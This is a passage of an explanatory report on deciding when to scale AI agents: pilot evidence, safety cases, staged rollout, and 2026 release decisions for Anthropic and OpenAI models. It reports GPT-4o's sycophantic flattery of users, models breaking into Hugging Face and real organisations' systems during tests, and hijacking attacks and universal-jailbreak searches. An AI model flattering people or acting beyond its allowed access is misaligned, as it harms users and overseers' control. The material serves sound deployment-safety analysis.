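With G = 2, C = 3 and T = 0.3, detecting 34% of abuse is enough to make it unprofitable. These values might describe a customer who asks for false refunds and could lose an account. An anonymous attacker who plants instructions on a web page may lose nothing when caught. If C = 0, the required detection rate rises to 85%, and if the attacker also has no honest alternative (T = 0), no detection rate below 100% is enough. A clean pilot is therefore better evidence about abuse by identifiable customers than about attacks by strangers.

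A pilot is more informative if the team counts attacks on the agent. If the logs contain 300 real attempts to hijack the agent and none succeeded, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the success rate of similar attacks. Going 300 days without an incident does not establish such a bound. Even with a count, the estimate is likely to make the agent look safer than it is, because an attack subtle enough to fool the agent may also evade the software that flags attacks in the logs.

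### Why an average misleads

Averaging an agent's scores for attack resistance and pilot performance can hide what the team should do next. Suppose one agent scores 60 for attack resistance and 100 in its pilot, and another scores 85 and 75. Both average 80, but the first needs human approval wherever hostile text can reach it, while the second needs its ordinary mistakes fixed.

The two scores also measure different quantities. Srivastava points out that planted attempts can show what share of them a safeguard stops, but not how common such attempts are or how often the safeguard blocks legitimate requests. Evaluators can measure those two rates in real traffic, though it won't show how well the safeguard would handle a rare attack that hasn't yet appeared. A high score on one measure can't make up for not knowing the other. The estimate of expected harm can legitimately multiply an attack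 success rate by an encounter rate because each number keeps its own meaning, but the result will be poor if the encounter rate is a guess.

Srivastava found that sample software Amazon Web Services publishes for ranking AI projects gave an invented project a composite score of 4.4 and the verdict "conditional go", even though its risk score was the maximum of 25. The code rejects a project only if three conditions all hold, but its documentation says any one of them is enough. Under the documented rule, the same project is a "no go".

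*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate that tests each new version of a company's internal marketing assistant on five measures, without averaging them: completed tasks, memory of earlier parts of a conversation, speed, safety, and whether answers that need sources cite them. The company promotes a version only if it passes all five. It rejects any version that falls below 70% of the target on any measure, and holds one that narrowly misses a target until engineers examine it. In 38 test runs, the gate rejected two versions, both for missing sources, and would have promoted both without that measure.

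The safety threshold is weaker than the rest of the rule. A version can fail one safety test in 20 and still pass, and one that fails a third of them would only have to wait for review. Those limits may be tolerable for an internal assistant, but not for an agent that can send money.

### Minimum requirements and forecast rates

For severe harms, the team should set a separate minimum standard that the agent must meet, however large its benefits or clean its record. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a rule of this kind, which bars deployment of a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. This is the right kind of rule, but "sufficiently" leaves a lot to the decision-maker's judgment. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the higher "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires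 stronger safeguards.

A smaller team can be more specific. For the email assistant, it might require that ordinary code, rather than the model, stops private attachments from being sent without approval, and that testers fail to get one past that code in 1,000 varied attempts. If any attempt succeeds, the team fixes that route and starts again, even though the assistant saved its pilot users seven minutes a day.

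The team should forecast how often common, reversible harms will occur, using deployment simulation or reviewed drafts, and compare that rate with the limit. The comparison should leave room for errors as large as those in the team's past forecasts. The rate doesn't have to be the lowest possible, because waiting for an assistant that never proposed a wrong time would deprive people of a useful product.

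The same error can cause minor or serious harm. A wrong meeting time is a nuisance for most people, but it could be serious if the meeting is a cancer appointment. The team therefore has to classify harms by their effect on people as well as by what the agent did.

### Writing the argument down

The team still has to explain why its evidence supports this particular expansion. A safety case does this by linking a claim to the reasons and evidence for it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers now use them in many areas, including cars, health care and tall buildings.

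Here is a short invented case for letting the assistant answer routine meeting requests without approval:

**Claim:** *For the next 90 days, version 12 can answer routine meeting requests from these 2,000 users' contacts without approval, with at most one harmful reply in 1,000 and no disclosure of private mail.*

| Supporting claim | Reason and evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can't extract private mail | Replies use a fixed template, and 2,000 attacks on its code got no private text out | The times it offers reveal when a user is away from home |
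| Ordinary errors stay under the limit | Independent reviewers found no harmful reply among 3,000 original drafts | The drafts came mostly from English speakers |
| The team can limit a new fault | Staff detected a planted fault and halted the agent in 12 minutes | The fault occurred at noon on a weekday |
| The evidence applies to this version | Only the approval rule has changed since the tests | The model's supplier has changed the model without notice |

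The last column is probably the most useful, because critics can start there and the team can see which new facts should reopen the decision. The case also separates red-team results from pilot records, because they support different claims. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) groups red-teaming and user studies together as "empirical" evidence. That is reasonable for a catalogue, but a team that treated them as interchangeable would again be averaging evidence for different claims.

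People can easily end up writing a safety case after they have already made the decision, which safety engineers call "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers are at risk of this because they mostly build their cases at the end, from tests that found no problem. They say an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and that tests such as firing birds at it are only part of the argument. By the same reasoning, showing that an assistant has no permission to delete mail makes a much stronger case than showing that it didn't delete any in tests.

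Some AI safety researchers doubt that the format is worth the effort. Feakins and colleagues discuss an objection from Greenblatt, who would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. That is a fair complaint about long documents full of diagrams, but a team that writes the claim first will know which evidence it lacks. In the example, the team would notice before the launch that nobody had tested a halt at three in the morning.

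A newer worry is that the person who signs the safety case may not understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) that a good case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. Now people work under greater time pressure, and AI can write a coherent case that nobody has thought through. The researchers propose that decision-makers write a statement of their own understanding, including what they don't grasp and whether it matters. Others could then test whether the decision-makers can explain, reason from, challenge and revise the argument, and predict what would happen in a new situation.

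The researchers tried the method on a fictional robot company that wanted an AI agent to write code for its products, and found that working through the argument changed the system and the decision as well as the document. But they did not try their tests on real decision-makers, so nobody knows whether the tests separate people who understand a case from people who have memorised it. A simpler version is still worth having. Before the meeting, the person who will sign could predict the results of two or three tests they haven't seen.

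OpenAI has begun to apply the idea of safety cases to training as well as release. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called such cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

### PilotGate: scale, extend or redesign

Srivastava's software, PilotGate (November 2026), turns much of this into explicit rules. An agent must pass both a risk gate and a value gate under the permissions, human checks, limits and volume proposed for the next stage.

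| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Both gates pass | Scale |
| Evidence is too weak, or doesn't apply to the proposed stage | Extend the pilot |
| The risk gate fails | Redesign |
| The value gate fails | Redesign or stop |

An absolute prohibition, such as having no legal basis for using the data, stops the project before any of these rules apply.

The scheme's best feature is that it separates missing evidence, which more piloting can supply, from bad evidence, which more piloting can't fix. In one of Srivastava's invented examples, an agent pays refunds after a person approves each one. Its pilot would cover 150 refunds a day of up to $50, while the company wants 1,644 a day of up to $200. The PilotGate decision is to redesign the plan, because the risk would be too high at that scale even if every safeguard worked. A longer pilot would have wasted money. An assistant for reconciling accounts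 gets a longer pilot because its only evidence is a before-and-after comparison. A third product, which answers staff questions, works well and people use it, but it fails on value because it loses about $162,000 a year.

PilotGate also limits when test results count. Results from an agent that needs human approval never count for one that acts without it. A safeguard that fails a test loses the credit it earned by passing an earlier one. These rules came partly from a mistake by an earlier version of the software, which approved an expansion after reviewers had caught none of 59 planted bad refunds. It had used the 85% detection rate in the plan instead of the test result.

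Most of the numbers in PilotGate are policy choices, as Srivastava says openly. Some of them decide the outcome for a tool that recommends refunds:

| Setting | PilotGate's choice | Effect of another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in volume over which pilot evidence still counts | Up to 6 times | The example grows about 5.5 times, so a limit of 5 would require more piloting |
| Discount on the benefit measured in the pilot | 15% | With 30% the tool still scales, but with 50% the pilot continues |
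| Smallest acceptable yearly gain | $100,000 | At $150,000 the tool still scales, but at $200,000 the pilot continues |
| Largest acceptable expected yearly loss | $300,000 | A lower limit would require more reviewers or fewer refunds |
| Age at which a safeguard test expires | 180 days | A shorter period would require more frequent tests |

The risk ratings, the cut-offs for error rates and the minimum length of a study are also policy choices. A few numbers, such as how many planted errors reviewers must catch, can be calculated once someone has chosen a confidence level.

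The results can look more precise than they are. With the $300,000 limit on losses, the refund tool passes if staff can review 1,451 refunds a day and fails if they can review 1,450. The gate doesn't test the assumption that 1% of refunds are bad. If the true share were 1.1%, the expected loss with 1,451 reviews would rise from just under $300,000 to about $330,000, which is over the limit. All the examples use invented data, and Srivastava says the thresholds need testing in real organisations. A team could adopt the rules now, but it should choose its own numbers and check whether small changes to them reverse the decision.

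### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is a well-documented case of a wrong release decision. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company faced a familiar choice between trusting good metrics and heeding a few people's unease, although this case involved a chatbot rather than an agent and the problem wasn't an attack.

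OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company knew before and after the launch:

| Evidence | What it showed | Why it wasn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on stored questions | Results looked generally good | No test before launch tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | These mostly covered direct harm by malicious users | A flattered user isn't malicious |
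| A/B test, which compared versions among a small number of users | People seemed to like the new version | People often like agreement, even when it is bad for them |
| Expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | They had no measurement and hadn't specifically flagged sycophancy |
| The first weekend of full use | The problem was clear by Sunday | Everyone already had the update |

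OpenAI launched the update because users had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call". The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to the signals that trained the model. If people reward flattery, the same bias could both make the model flattering and raise its test score, so a good A/B result would add little independent evidence.

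The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If the company had held the rollout at 1% of them for three days, about five million people would have had the update when the problem became clear. But a slower rollout would have helped only if someone had been checking more than approval ratings, since the A/B test was also a small release and had not revealed the problem.

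OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence for them is a matter of judgement and A/B test results look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, offer some updates first to volunteers who want to give feedback, and announce small updates and their known limitations.

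A written concern from a tester should delay the launch until somebody has turned it into a specific test. This gives experts more weight without letting any uneasy tester veto a launch, since experienced testers will sometimes dislike a harmless change of tone. In this case, the team could have given both versions a few hundred bad plans and counted how often each one praised them. That would probably have taken days, and the old version was working well enough in the meantime.

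### Releasing in small steps and reversing quickly

Every launch after a gate should also start small. If the assistant sends two emails a day for each user and a fault spoils 1% of them, a release to a million people would produce about 830 bad emails an hour, and a release to 10,000 people would produce about eight.

The rarer the fault the team wants to catch, the longer it needs to stay at 10,000 users. Those users send 20,000 emails a day, so a fault that spoils 1% of emails appears within minutes. To rule out a fault that spoils one email in 10,000, the team would need 30,000 emails without it, which takes a day and a half. Ruling out a one-in-a-million fault would take 150 days. A small first release therefore protects well against broken updates, but the agent still has to meet the minimum requirements on rare, severe harms.

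A useful default for automatic halts is to stop unless somebody can show that the alarm is false. OpenAI adopted such a rule for training runs and evaluations in August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff must pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. A delay of up to an hour might be acceptable for an email assistant with 10,000 users, but for an agent that makes payments, it would be better to pause first and investigate afterwards.

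An agent can be harder to roll back than a chatbot because the new version may have scheduled emails, saved false notes to its memory or left a booking half finished. The team needs a list of such unfinished actions and a way to cancel them. Rolling back can also reopen a security hole that the update closed. If so, it is safer to switch off the affected permission until a fix is ready.

### Counting incidents and checking forecasts

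Incident counts are of little use without the total number of actions the agent took. Suppose an assistant sent eight harmful emails in May and 12 in June. If it sent 400,000 emails in May and 1.2 million in June, the rate halved, from 20 per million to 10. But if all 12 of June's incidents came from a new feature that sent only 60,000 emails, that feature's rate was 200 per million. The team should report both the overall rate and the feature's rate, along with how it found the incidents, because better detection can raise the reported rate even when the true rate has fallen.

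Someone also has to act on the figures. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that monitoring was more useful when hospitals linked it to a procedure for correcting problems. For each alarm, the team should name the person who will respond, the action they will take and the deadline.

The team should then compare the outcome with what it forecast at the gate. If it expected 10 harmful emails per million and got 30, it should find out whether the simulation was poor, users behaved differently or reviewers had missed errors in the pilot. Until it knows, it should assume its next forecast could also be too low by a factor of three. A record of past forecasts also helps a board judge how far to trust a team's confidence, for example when four of its last five forecasts were wrong.

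### Which updates need which tests

Repeating every test after every update would be too slow, and repeating none would make the original approval meaningless. The tests to repeat depend on what has changed:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Wording of the approval screen | Planted errors, to see whether users still notice them |
| The agent's instructions | Replayed requests, known attacks and a sample of ordinary tasks |
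| A safeguard | Old attacks, new attacks designed for the fix, and ordinary tasks it might block |
| The model | All of the safety tests, with new attacks, then a small release; also the benefit comparison if the change is large |
| A new tool or permission | New threat scenarios and a new pilot with approval; the count of clean uses restarts at zero |
| A new language or group of users | A representative sample of their requests, with separate error rates |
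| Many more users of the same version | Reviewers' capacity, the speed of a halt, and the estimate of what an attack would earn |

The team should test changes together as well as separately. OpenAI had found each part of the GPT-4o update beneficial individually, but initially assessed that the combination may have caused the model's sycophancy.

Some tests also need to be repeated on a schedule, because attackers improve even if the agent stays the same. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires the company to revise a model's safety report if further training changes the model's capabilities or a new integration raises the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The company also reconsiders the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. Reviewing both after changes and on a schedule is sensible, though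 six months is a long time between attack tests for an agent that reads strangers' email.

Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company that makes medical AI can submit a plan for future updates along with its product. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effects they may have (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one. The guidance also covers which changes still need an application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

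A team can use this approach for an agent. Its plan might allow new instructions and minor model updates that pass named tests, but require a new gate decision before the agent gains any permission or needs less human approval. Reviewers would then not have to check every reworded prompt and would have time for changes that increase exposure.

The approach suits agents less well for two reasons. A medical device company usually knows which changes it wants to make, while a team that rents its model from a supplier may not learn of a change until it takes effect. Attack tests named in a plan also go out of date, as Anthropic's browser test did, so the plan should specify how testers will look for new attacks as well as listing known ones.

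Small permitted changes can add up, as with the stages of GPT-2's release. If a plan lets each update raise the error rate by 5% over the previous version's, 12 updates could raise the rate by about 80% without breaking the rule. The team should therefore compare every update with both the version that passed the gate and the one it replaces.

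## Who decides, and what recent releases were judged on

Most agents run on a model that a large developer controls, so a team can pass all its own gates and still lose access to the model. Anthropic's customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, when the company switched it off three days after release in response to a US government order. The shutdown was one of four decisions about powerful models between April and June that outsiders can compare in some detail.

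| Decision | Who decided | Main evidence | Who got access first | What ended the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public, 7 April | Anthropic | The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major software | 11 partner organisations and over 40 others | Anthropic judged its new safeguards good enough and released Fable 5 |
| Release Claude Fable 5, 9 June | Anthropic, after outside testing | Testers found no general way around the safeguards | The public | No restriction at first |
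| Bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | US Commerce Department | A report of one way around Fable 5's safeguards | Selected US organisations, which regained Mythos 5 on 26 June | For Fable 5, a new safeguard, government tests and promises by Anthropic, 30 June |
| Limit GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI, at the government's request | Strong abilities in hacking, coding and biology | About 20 customers approved by the government | Government tests and approval, 9 July |

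### Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that early signs in training worried the company enough to spend 24 hours checking the model before most staff could use it, which it had never done before. Staff began using the model on 24 February. Tests showed that it could find and exploit flaws in operating systems and web browsers that the software's makers didn't know about. Anthropic decided to offer the model only for defensive security work.

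A footnote adds that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on severe risks, did not require this restriction. Anthropic deserves credit for applying it anyway, but a less careful company with the same rules could have released the model without breaking them.

The first users included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, although he had criticized the Chrome pilot. Anthropic said it hoped to give everyone similar abilities once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

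Nine weeks later, Anthropic decided that it had the safeguards it needed for a public release. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to the security partners, and released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that send requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

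Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, an attack that makes a model behave as if its safeguards were absent, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. If testers find such attacks at a steady rate, then by the rule of three, 1,000 hours without one rules out only rates above about one in 330 hours. A hundred equally skilled attackers working 10 hours a week would put in 1,000 hours every week. Anthropic accepted that somebody would probably succeed eventually. It aimed to make success slow and expensive enough for its monitoring to catch, and began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help.

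The government's order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

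The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that even the company's small Haiku 4.5 could write the same code. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk that other public models didn't already pose.

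The administration's complaint was partly about Anthropic's conduct. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A poor response to a minor flaw could justify doubts about how a company would handle a serious one, but outsiders can't judge whether that applies here without knowing what Anthropic did.

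Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and said the few answers that still get through might be too vague to help an attacker. It also promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its restrictions after the company agreed to commitments like these. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop.

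The technical evidence alone doesn't easily explain the reversal. The department's own testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the promises and the repaired relationship may have mattered as much as the new classifier.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests, which then go to Opus 4.8. A team whose coding agent had passed its tests on Fable 5 in June would have had a somewhat different agent in July without changing anything, so the team should have rerun a sample of ordinary tasks.

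### How OpenAI's limit ended

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company had shown the government its plans and that officials had asked it to start with a small group of partners. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI proposed names for this group and the government gave feedback. OpenAI did not name the roughly 20 approved customers.

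OpenAI's evidence was mostly about hacking. In tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. The company therefore judged Sol to be below the "Critical" level in its safety rules, but conceded that such thresholds can't cover every way people might use a model. It had also used the equivalent of 700,000 hours on A100 AI chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. That figure measures the effort put into the search, but to judge the safeguards, a decision-maker would also need to know how many attacks it found, how serious they were and how many still worked.

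The limit ended on 9 July, 13 days after it began. Quartz (2026) reports that CAISI evaluated the model, OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, and the administration then approved a broad release. Lutnick took part, as did the treasury secretary and the national cyber director. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" during the talks. The government had published no criteria for approval, so outsiders can't tell which changes it required or what would have made it refuse.

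### What the decisions left out

All four decisions depended on security and misuse. The companies had also collected evidence about benefit and everyday reliability, but none presented it as a condition for release.

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for invented facts, political bias and its responses to people at risk of self-harm. It considered its tests of ordinary conversation less relevant because few people would use the model. For Fable 5, it published praise from customers with early access. The payments company Stripe reported that the model had changed a large body of code in a day, and said the job would have taken a team more than two months. Stripe may be right, but the two-month figure is its own estimate, and Anthropic chose which comments to publish.

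OpenAI came closest to testing everyday reliability. It said its preview was partly meant to find out whether legitimate users could do their normal work despite blocks and delays from the safeguards. But the preview's users were 20 government-approved organisations, which are a small and unrepresentative sample of the public.

The arguments in June were also more about people tricking the model than about what it might do by itself. At launch, Anthropic rated Mythos 5's misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. By September, after its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic had concluded that its checks before release had missed severe misalignment. The new classifier did not address that problem, because it screens for dangerous requests by users.

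Concentrating on misuse is reasonable for a general-purpose model, because nobody could measure its benefit in every possible job and misuse can harm people who never chose to use it. But clearance based on misuse testing is weak evidence about any particular agent built on the model. If a clinic used Fable 5 to renew prescriptions, it could not learn from CAISI's tests whether the agent notices that a hospital has changed a patient's dose.

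### The companies' own rules

By December 2025, 12 companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All 12 policies included safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability, but only nine set conditions for halting a deployment. The most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. A few policies covered more ordinary harms. Cohere's, for example, included discriminatory results and insecure code.

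OpenAI's rules have a similar emphasis. In May 2026, the company published a framework explaining how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). Under it, OpenAI estimates the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control before deployment, and is still developing a method for harmful manipulation. An agent could pose none of these risks and still make frequent ordinary errors, such as sending a tenth of its users to the wrong airport.

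Every policy that METR examined also allows for updates. These are necessary because the risks change, but they also let a company weaken its own rules. OpenAI's overhaul of its rules in August 2026 was clearly necessary. The company described its original framework, written largely in 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack by themselves (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*).

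Under the April 2025 version, an internal advisory group recommended safeguards, OpenAI's leaders could accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversaw them. The committee seems to have some influence. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally asked for a delay twice, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Outsiders would learn more if OpenAI published the reasons and what changed during each delay.

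OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first is useful because OpenAI discovered the failures of its long-running model during staff use, when the model could already act on real systems.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The pause goes further than most written policies would have required. As with Mythos Preview, however, the restriction concerns misuse, and the company imposed it on itself and can decide alone when to end it.

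### Which rules are binding

| Rule | Force | What it asks for | Does it cover benefit or everyday reliability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2 June 2026 | Voluntary | Developers give the government up to 30 days to examine powerful models before release | No, it concerns national security |
| US export-control order, 12 June | Binding until the government lifted it | Anthropic bars foreign nationals from two models | No |
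| White House accord, 29 September | Voluntary | Companies form safety teams and hire outside auditors | Not directly |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Binding on large frontier developers | Developers publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks | No |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with binding duties | Developers set measurable levels of severe risk | No |
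| EU rules on testing in real conditions | Binding on the high-risk systems they cover | An approved plan, consent, oversight and a time limit | They govern the test but set no pass mark |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness | Reliability, but not benefit |

The line between voluntary and binding limits blurred in June. The executive order described participation as voluntary, and officials were still designing the process when OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit GPT-5.6. Quartz notes that a list of approved customers went further than the executive order. But two weeks before the request, the government had issued a binding order that in effect took the best public model from Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, off the market. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic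 Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called that order an escalation in the government's use of export controls.

The September accord is a set of promises that companies made to the White House. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start work a month before the standards are settled. This matters little if they spend January learning how the companies work, but a certificate issued before the standards are settled would tell the public almost nothing.

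California's law requires a company to follow the policy it publishes, so violating that policy can break the law. But the company still defines the thresholds in the policy, so two developers could set very different limits and both comply with the law.

The EU's AI Act has the rules most like those for a clinical trial. Under Article 60, a company that wants to test certain high-risk systems on real people before putting them on the market must submit a plan to a national authority. The authority can refuse, though in many countries the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. The test can normally last up to six months and can be extended once by up to six more. Participants must generally give informed consent and can withdraw, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

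That last condition suits a system that ranks job applicants, because an employer can ignore the ranking. It would be much harder to meet for an agent that sends the rejection letters. The time limit also means a test could miss harms that take longer to appear. An ordinary email assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so none of these conditions would apply to its pilot.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, the only rules in the table that would make companies show everyday reliability. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, the AI Act won't require proof that people are better off, though the EU's separate law on medical devices does require evidence that benefits outweigh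 risks for some health agents.

### Who should decide

Developers know their models best and can act fastest. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview when no law required it, and in the month before Fable 5's launch it doubled the number of staff working on cybersecurity safeguards. No outside body could have ordered either step as quickly. But developers earn money from a release and lose customers to rivals during a delay. Anthropic may have been right to decide in April that the public should wait for safeguards and in June that its safeguards were ready, but it was judging its own work both times.

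Letting a developer choose the first users also gives those users an advantage over companies left out. The partners' nine-week head start with Mythos Preview was valuable for defence, and other people benefited whenever a partner fixed software they also used. But a small supplier of hospital software got no such help with its own code. The companies with access were mostly large, and some sell AI or security products that compete with those of companies left out.

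Independent evaluators reduce the conflict of interest if they run their own tests and can publish the results. They already find things that developers miss, as Amazon's researchers did, though Amazon is hardly independent of Anthropic. Evaluators' main difficulty is depending on developers for access and often for time. The UK institute had only a brief initial period to test Fable 5. Under the accord, the companies will hire their own auditors, who may fear losing the contract after an unflattering report. Auditors would have less reason for that fear if a common fund paid them and someone other than the developer assigned them.

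Even good evaluators can't stop a release unless the developer has agreed to act on their findings or a government requires it to. A government can also bind every company at once, so that careful companies don't lose business to less careful ones, and it should care about people who are neither users nor shareholders. Anthropic said on 12 June that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments under a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the order against it did not meet that description.

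The objections to how the US government used this power are serious. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, said officials were choosing who could have the newest model with "No law. No process. No oversight." Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result "a backdoor licensing regime". Critics told Fortune that officials could favour some companies over others without published criteria or a right of appeal.

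The government had conflicts of interest too. When it approved GPT-5.6, it was discussing whether to take a stake in OpenAI, as Altman confirmed. It was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic over the company's objections to military uses of AI. There is no proof that either conflict affected a decision, but nobody can check because the process is secret.

The order to Anthropic took effect immediately, and OpenAI's review took 13 days, though people often worry that governments will be too slow. Amodei's June essay compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. Thirteen days is a short delay for checking a model that might help people attack hospitals or banks. OpenAI objected more to the precedent, warning that such limits keep the best tools from defenders as well as from ordinary users.

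Published criteria would answer many of these complaints, and Anthropic has proposed some with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The criteria would rate a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would score low on the first two but might score high on the last two, because Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The overall rating would depend on how the scores were combined, which the June proposal did not settle.

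Under the first criterion, as with GPT-2, small increases in danger can add up. The government would therefore also need a fixed limit, such as a list of attacks that no public model may help a novice complete.

Requiring approval from the developer, an evaluator and a government agency would let fewer dangerous models through but block more safe ones. Suppose each misses a dangerous model 30% of the time and wrongly blocks a safe one 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss a dangerous model only 2.7% of the time, but at least one blocks a safe model about 27% of the time. If all three rely on the developer's tests, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the chance that all three miss a dangerous model could stay close to 30%. The evaluator and the agency therefore add much more protection if they run tests the developer didn't design.
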